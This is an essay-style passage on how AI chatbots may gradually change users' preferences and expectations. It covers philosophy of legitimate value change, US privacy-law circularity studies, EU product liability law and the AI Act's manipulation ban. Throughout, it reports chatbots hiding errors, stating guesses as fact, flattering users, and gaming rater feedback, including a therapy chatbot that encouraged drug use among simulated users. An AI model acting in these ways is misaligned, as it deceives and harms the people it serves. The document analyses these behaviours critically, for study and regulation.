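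But people often can't judge an experience they haven't had. A programmer who has never let an agent work alone might refuse to try it, and later be glad that a colleague persuaded her. Always following a person's earlier wishes would stop her from learning this, and would hold people to wishes they have outgrown. If someone has used chatbots since childhood, AI may have shaped even their earliest wishes.

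We could instead give both selves a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew considers whether to adopt a child when becoming a parent might change his values. In such cases, he proposes treating himself as a group of selves with different values and deciding on behalf of all of them. This is a sensible way to think about one's own life, but it is harder for a company to apply. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone would have to decide how much weight each self gets, and that a person is more than a collection of moments. If the company also decides which later selves come to exist, it can use them to outvote the earlier one. Letting every possible self veto a policy, as unambiguous desirability does, avoids this problem but often permits only inaction.

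Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest a better question to ask in advance, which is whether the person would accept how their preferences are changed. They distinguish ordinary preferences from meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. People can also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to end up liking jazz and still object if subliminal messages caused it. On this view, a change can be permissible even if the person didn't choose the result, as long as they accept how it came about. Franklin and colleagues count learning and deliberately working on one's character as acceptable, and subliminal influence and induced addiction as manipulation.

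A new user could therefore say that she is willing to let evidence and experience change her mind, but not flattery or repetition. She would probably accept the honest warning and reject the hidden booking error. She might like a warm manner but object to a chatbot claiming feelings because its developers had trained it to. Hardly anyone would agree to let repeated mistakes lower their standards, even if they might later accept a cheaper product that makes more mistakes.

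Franklin and colleagues point out that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Meta-preferences can also change, as people's views on confiding in chatbots seemed to do within days in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. So a company that relies on meta-preferences should first record what people accept, ask again later, and investigate any large change before treating it as new permission.

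### Judging how a change comes about

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, argues that we should judge the process that changes a person's values instead of asking whether the person was right before or after the change. In *Premise one*, part of a series of posts on what she calls the value change problem, Ammann (2023) claims people's values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* summarizes the problem: AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

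Ammann judges whether a change in what someone values is legitimate by how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it along the way. She compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches whatever a recommender shows him, which includes a lot of jazz. Ammann considers the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate. She finds the third ambiguous, because he never set out to explore jazz and the company's incentives shaped what he saw, but nobody forced him to watch.

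*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) discusses how a person can direct a change in her own values. The puzzle is that if her new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't really changed, but if they don't, the change seems to be something that happened to her. Callard's solution is that a person's efforts can make sense in terms of the values she is working toward, rather than the ones she already has. For example, a man who can't yet explain what is good about jazz may go to concerts to find out.

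This test handles some AI cases that approval can't. A user who doesn't know that her booking failed can't correct her course, so her contentment is irrelevant. An announced default passes if people can easily find the setting and switch it back. The warm manner is as ambiguous as the recommender, because people can leave at any time but may not realize what is changing. The traveler who stopped complaining about small repeated mistakes could start again, but nothing prompts her to decide whether to. A company could prompt her by occasionally showing her what she said at the start that she would accept.

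The test also rules out some changes that most people would welcome. Someone who enters a strict treatment program for addiction, for example, may want it to be hard to leave. Ammann accepts that her test has such drawbacks, and that it would even forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. She thinks giving up the test would risk much worse outcomes.

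Her warning about preventing legitimate change matters just as much here. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's concept of value collapse, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and gradually stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A student who starts out curious can end up caring only about grades. An AI assistant that recommends hobbies to fit someone's existing tastes could have a similar effect, because it would never suggest one that might change them. A company that froze its chatbot to match what users wanted on their first day would avoid changing their standards but give them less chance to discover better ones.

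### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI, partly because they change and it isn't clear whose version should count. They propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should help set those standards. They argue that much of current training already works this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether it satisfies their own wishes.

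For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets their values develop through exploration and reflection, and it also considers other people's interests.

Asking what a good assistant would do gives clear answers where a user's approval is an unreliable guide. A good assistant tells a user that her booking failed, however she later feels about being told. It also admits when it is guessing. The role can justify some warmth too, since we want human assistants to be friendly, but it doesn't call for an AI to claim that it has lived a life.

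Defining manipulation by the ideal is circular, because the ideal includes not manipulating people. The ideal also depends on what people think assistants are like, which AI is changing. If people spend ten years using chatbots that guess closing times, those who help set the standard may sincerely say that a good assistant is allowed to guess. Comparing AI with older roles would help, because a human travel agent who invented closing times would soon lose customers. It would also help to write down the standards before people see what a new model does, as Szymanski and colleagues suggest for judging an AI's answers.

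### Teaching, unintended influence and leaving people alone

All teaching changes what people believe and want, so a definition that counted every deliberate influence as manipulation would include teaching. Carroll and colleagues make this point about software that chooses the order of math exercises, which has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs and would be useless without that incentive. Pupils can also ask for such influence, for example by choosing an app to help them learn more math.

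But an AI tutor can still manipulate its pupils, depending on what the company rewards. If the reward is based on how much pupils say they learned, the tutor could earn it by making the exercises easy and praising every answer, and most pupils might honestly report that they were learning a lot. Lowering their standards wouldn't work if the reward were based on how many new problems they could solve. Chatbots trained on ratings can also be rewarded for lowering people's standards.

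Some philosophers count some reckless conduct as manipulation even among people, which weakens the objection that an AI can't manipulate because it has no intentions. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator must intend his goal but need only be reckless about how he achieves it. A company can meet that condition when it trains a chatbot for approval and doesn't check how the chatbot gets it. The company might have pleaded ignorance before anyone knew that such training could teach a model to hide errors, but that is much harder now that several experiments have found models exploiting their raters.

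A company influences people even if it tries not to. Kanwal and Tran argue that any design makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. If a chatbot gives no warning, the traveler keeps whatever belief she already had, perhaps that it looks up closing times in a database. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a plain tone was the most persuasive of the three tested, though it seems neutral. A company can choose among these influences and test whether users end up with more accurate beliefs and can still change their minds.

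## Laws and company rules that depend on what people expect

If a rule protects only what people reasonably expect, anyone who can lower people's expectations can weaken the rule. Suppose a chatbot company is liable whenever its product falls short of what most users expect. In the first year, 80 of 100 users expect the chatbot to admit when it is guessing, so a user harmed by a confident wrong answer wins her case. After five years of confident guesses, only 20 expect it, and the same claim fails even though the chatbot is no better. Lawyers call this circularity and have argued about it for decades in US privacy law.

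### Whether expectations of privacy follow the law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the police. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have asked whether the police invaded an expectation of privacy "that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". If so, the police usually needed a warrant. Marinotti's *Escaping Circularity* describes the common objection that this test is circular, because courts and society's expectations supposedly follow each other.

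In 1978 the Supreme Court tried to solve this problem by saying that legitimate expectations must rest on something outside Fourth Amendment law, such as property law or society's shared understandings. A year later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, it recognized that a government could change those understandings too. The Court gave the example of a government announcing on national television that the police could now enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, so judges would have to replace a predictive expectation with a normative one, asking how much privacy people should have rather than how much they think they will have.

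The Court still decided that case by predicting what people expect. According to the National Constitution Center's *Administering the Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age*, it doubted that people expect privacy in the phone numbers they dial, and it allowed the police to record a suspect's without a warrant. Judges usually make such claims without survey evidence. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) found that few courts have embraced empirical research on privacy, even when lawyers present it.

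Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether people's expectations follow the law in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*. In June 2014, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision surprised many observers and led the evening news on two national networks. The researchers surveyed 700 American adults two weeks before the ruling, 751 a week after it, 1,399 about a year later and 1,294 a year after that.

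Participants imagined an arrest and considered eight ways the police might search the arrested person's phone. For each one, they said whether the person would reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the police could legally do it without a warrant. They answered the same questions about eight physical searches, such as opening packages in a car. These served as a comparison because the ruling didn't change the law on them.

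| Time of survey | Privacy expected for phones (1 to 5) | Phone searches thought to need a warrant | Physical searches thought to need a warrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks before | 2.79 | 66% | 48% |
| One week after | 3.00 | 72% | 50% |
| One year after | 2.74 | 66% | 47% |
| Two years after | 2.78 | 65% | 48% |

Expectations about phones rose slightly after the ruling, but only among the 40% of people who had heard of it. A year later, the rise had disappeared even among people who said they knew about the case. Expectations about physical searches didn't change significantly at any point.

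Kugler and Strahilevitz also told participants about the ruling at the end of each later survey and asked the phone questions again. Among people who hadn't already heard of it, the average privacy score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the rise in the week after the ruling. They think participants may simply have repeated what they had just read. A researcher who had run only this part, as a single-session experiment, would have concluded that expectations follow the law closely.

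The surveys are good evidence that a court ruling alone doesn't change what people expect, but they are less reassuring about AI. *Riley* gave people more privacy, and a ruling that took privacy away might have a different effect. Kugler and Strahilevitz also concede that expectations could change after five, ten or twenty years. They doubt this would matter much, partly because most people never see the police carry out searches and so can't get used to them. But people use chatbots every day, so they can easily get used to what chatbots do.

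Some expectations did fall during the study. On a similar five-point scale, people's belief that the police would violate privacy by remotely switching on a laptop's camera fell from 4.03 to 3.75 over the two years. For facial recognition at sports events, it fell from 2.67 to 2.47. Kugler and Strahilevitz note that *Riley* can't explain these changes, because they came late and went in the opposite direction from the ruling. Something else must have lowered expectations, perhaps growing familiarity with the technology.

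The researchers add that it is to the public's credit if expectations slowly adjust to new circumstances. This is fair for changes nobody controls, but less convincing when a company controls the product that lowers expectations and benefits from the result.

### What people are entitled to expect from a product

European law on defective products reduces this problem with a small change of wording. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product. Since a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

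The words "entitled to" mean that a court has to decide what users had a right to expect, so a company can't defend a dangerous chatbot just by showing that its users had learned to expect danger. The alternative test, safety required by law, doesn't depend on expectations. A company also can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, so a clause in the terms of service saying that users accept all errors wouldn't protect it.

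Companies can still influence the outcome, because courts must consider how a company presents its product, including any instructions. If a chatbot's maker clearly warns that the chatbot can't identify poisonous mushrooms, a court may decide that users weren't entitled to rely on it for that. This is reasonable if people notice the warning and act on it. But courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, which should make it harder for a company to defend itself with a warning that it knows most users ignore.

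A court normally judges a product by the standards of the time when it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control afterward, the time when that control ended. A company that constantly updates its chatbot may never have given up control, so a court might apply the standards of 2030 to a chatbot launched in 2027. This would help injured users if standards had risen by then, but it would help the company if judges had come to see the fault as normal.

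Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The Chatbot Arena voters who grew harsher toward unchanged models therefore wouldn't have a claim just because their standards had risen.

The directive also covers only some kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. A traveler who finds a museum closed has no claim under it. Someone who becomes seriously ill after months of talking to a companion chatbot might have one, if she can show that the chatbot was defective and caused her illness. That would be hard to show from her side of the conversations, but if her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include records of how the chatbot changed and what the company knew. If proving a defect is still excessively difficult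 for technical reasons, and she shows that one was likely, the court must presume the chatbot was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some ways of influencing people, regardless of what they expect. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

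A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions. A company must sell the AI system, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

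According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, a system can break the rule even if no human intended it to manipulate people, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude unintended influence. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they game human feedback. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use in this way, though only with simulated users.

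However, the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. It also says a chatbot's accidental false statements may not count as deceptive techniques, especially if the company has told users about the chatbot's limits and doesn't offer it for sensitive uses such as health. Warning users that a chatbot guesses can therefore help the company legally as well as helping them. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

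The table applies the four conditions to two kinds of gradual, unintended influence. The verdicts are tentative, because a real case would depend on its details.

| Condition | A chatbot trained on ratings gradually encourages a user's drug use | A chatbot's small mistakes gradually lower users' standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company offers or uses the system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses a banned technique | Probably, if it learned to exploit people's ratings | Doubtful, if the mistakes are accidental |
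| It distorts a decision | Yes, if she wouldn't otherwise have taken the drugs | Hard to prove, because users may just stop complaining |
| Significant harm is likely | Yes | Usually not |

Scholars have criticized the ban for missing slow changes like the one in the last column. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected that a similarly worded draft protected people's behavior but not their preferences. An AI could change what someone wants now and affect what she does only much later, when the connection would be hard to see. They recommended banning the manipulation of preferences as well, but the final text still refers to behavior.

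Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI helps much, because they can become attached to it anyway, and some evidence suggests that such labels increase trust.

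The Commission's guidelines address part of this criticism. Under them, effects on how people form opinions and beliefs count in deciding whether a decision was distorted. They also say that psychological harm can accumulate without being obvious at first, and that authorities can act before the harm occurs if it is reasonably likely. One example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behavior, which could lead to suicidal behavior.

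So the ban can cover gradual influence that nobody intended, but only when it leads to a harmful decision. This leaves out much of what the longer trials measured. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a warm chatbot made people want more companionship from AI, without any detectable effect on their emotional or social health. In the Commission's view, the ban doesn't cover a humanlike companion that makes people more engaged if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

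Circularity can return when authorities judge distortion. When a system affects a group, the guidelines tell authorities to consider its effect on an average member, borrowing from consumer law the idea of a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If everyone gets used to flattering chatbots, an authority might assume that such a person sees through flattery, even if it still works. Authorities can limit this problem by looking at evidence of how flattery affects people. The guidelines also allow them to consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to each user.

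*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended Article 5 for a different purpose, adding bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The new bans suggest a clearer way to deal with unintended influence. They cover systems designed to produce the material, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce it if the company hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Nobody has to prove that the system used a particular technique. A similar rule for manipulation could depend on whether a chatbot foreseeably makes some users seriously dependent on it, and on what the company did to prevent this. But dependence is much harder to recognize than an illegal image, so lawmakers would first have to say how to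 measure it.

### What AI companies ask of their own models

To reduce the risk of manipulation, the Commission encourages companies to be open about what their systems can do, give users control and follow good industry practice. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more detailed documents about how their models should behave. The table compares Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with the late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec.

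| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | What a check would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | Don't exploit psychological weaknesses or get around people's reasoning | Don't steer users toward an agenda of the model's own, including by hiding relevant facts | Usually one reply |
| Honesty about the AI | Never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | Don't claim to know whether the model is conscious | One reply |
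| Reliance | Don't try to maximize engagement or reliance; consider whether people would approve of their reliance on reflection | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance; support people's ties to others | Many conversations |

The rules on reliance are the most likely to catch slow changes. A chatbot can't apply them well by itself, because it may see only the current conversation. A helpful reply to someone who wants advice about a quarrel looks the same whether she asks once a year or has stopped talking to her friends. The company would need to follow people over time, as the longer trials did.

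Anthropic's rule also depends partly on people's approval, which the AI may have changed. This is somewhat less of a problem for OpenAI's rule, because a company can ask how often someone sees her friends without asking whether she minds seeing them less.

Rules applied to one reply at a time can also limit gradual changes if their standard stays fixed. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to convey how sure it is. Stating a guessed closing time as fact breaks that rule in the twelfth month as much as in the first, even if the traveler who asked has stopped caring. But checking replies one at a time can't detect harm from replies that are each acceptable. Friendly answers may each be honest, and a company has to look at months of them to find out whether they are making someone dependent.
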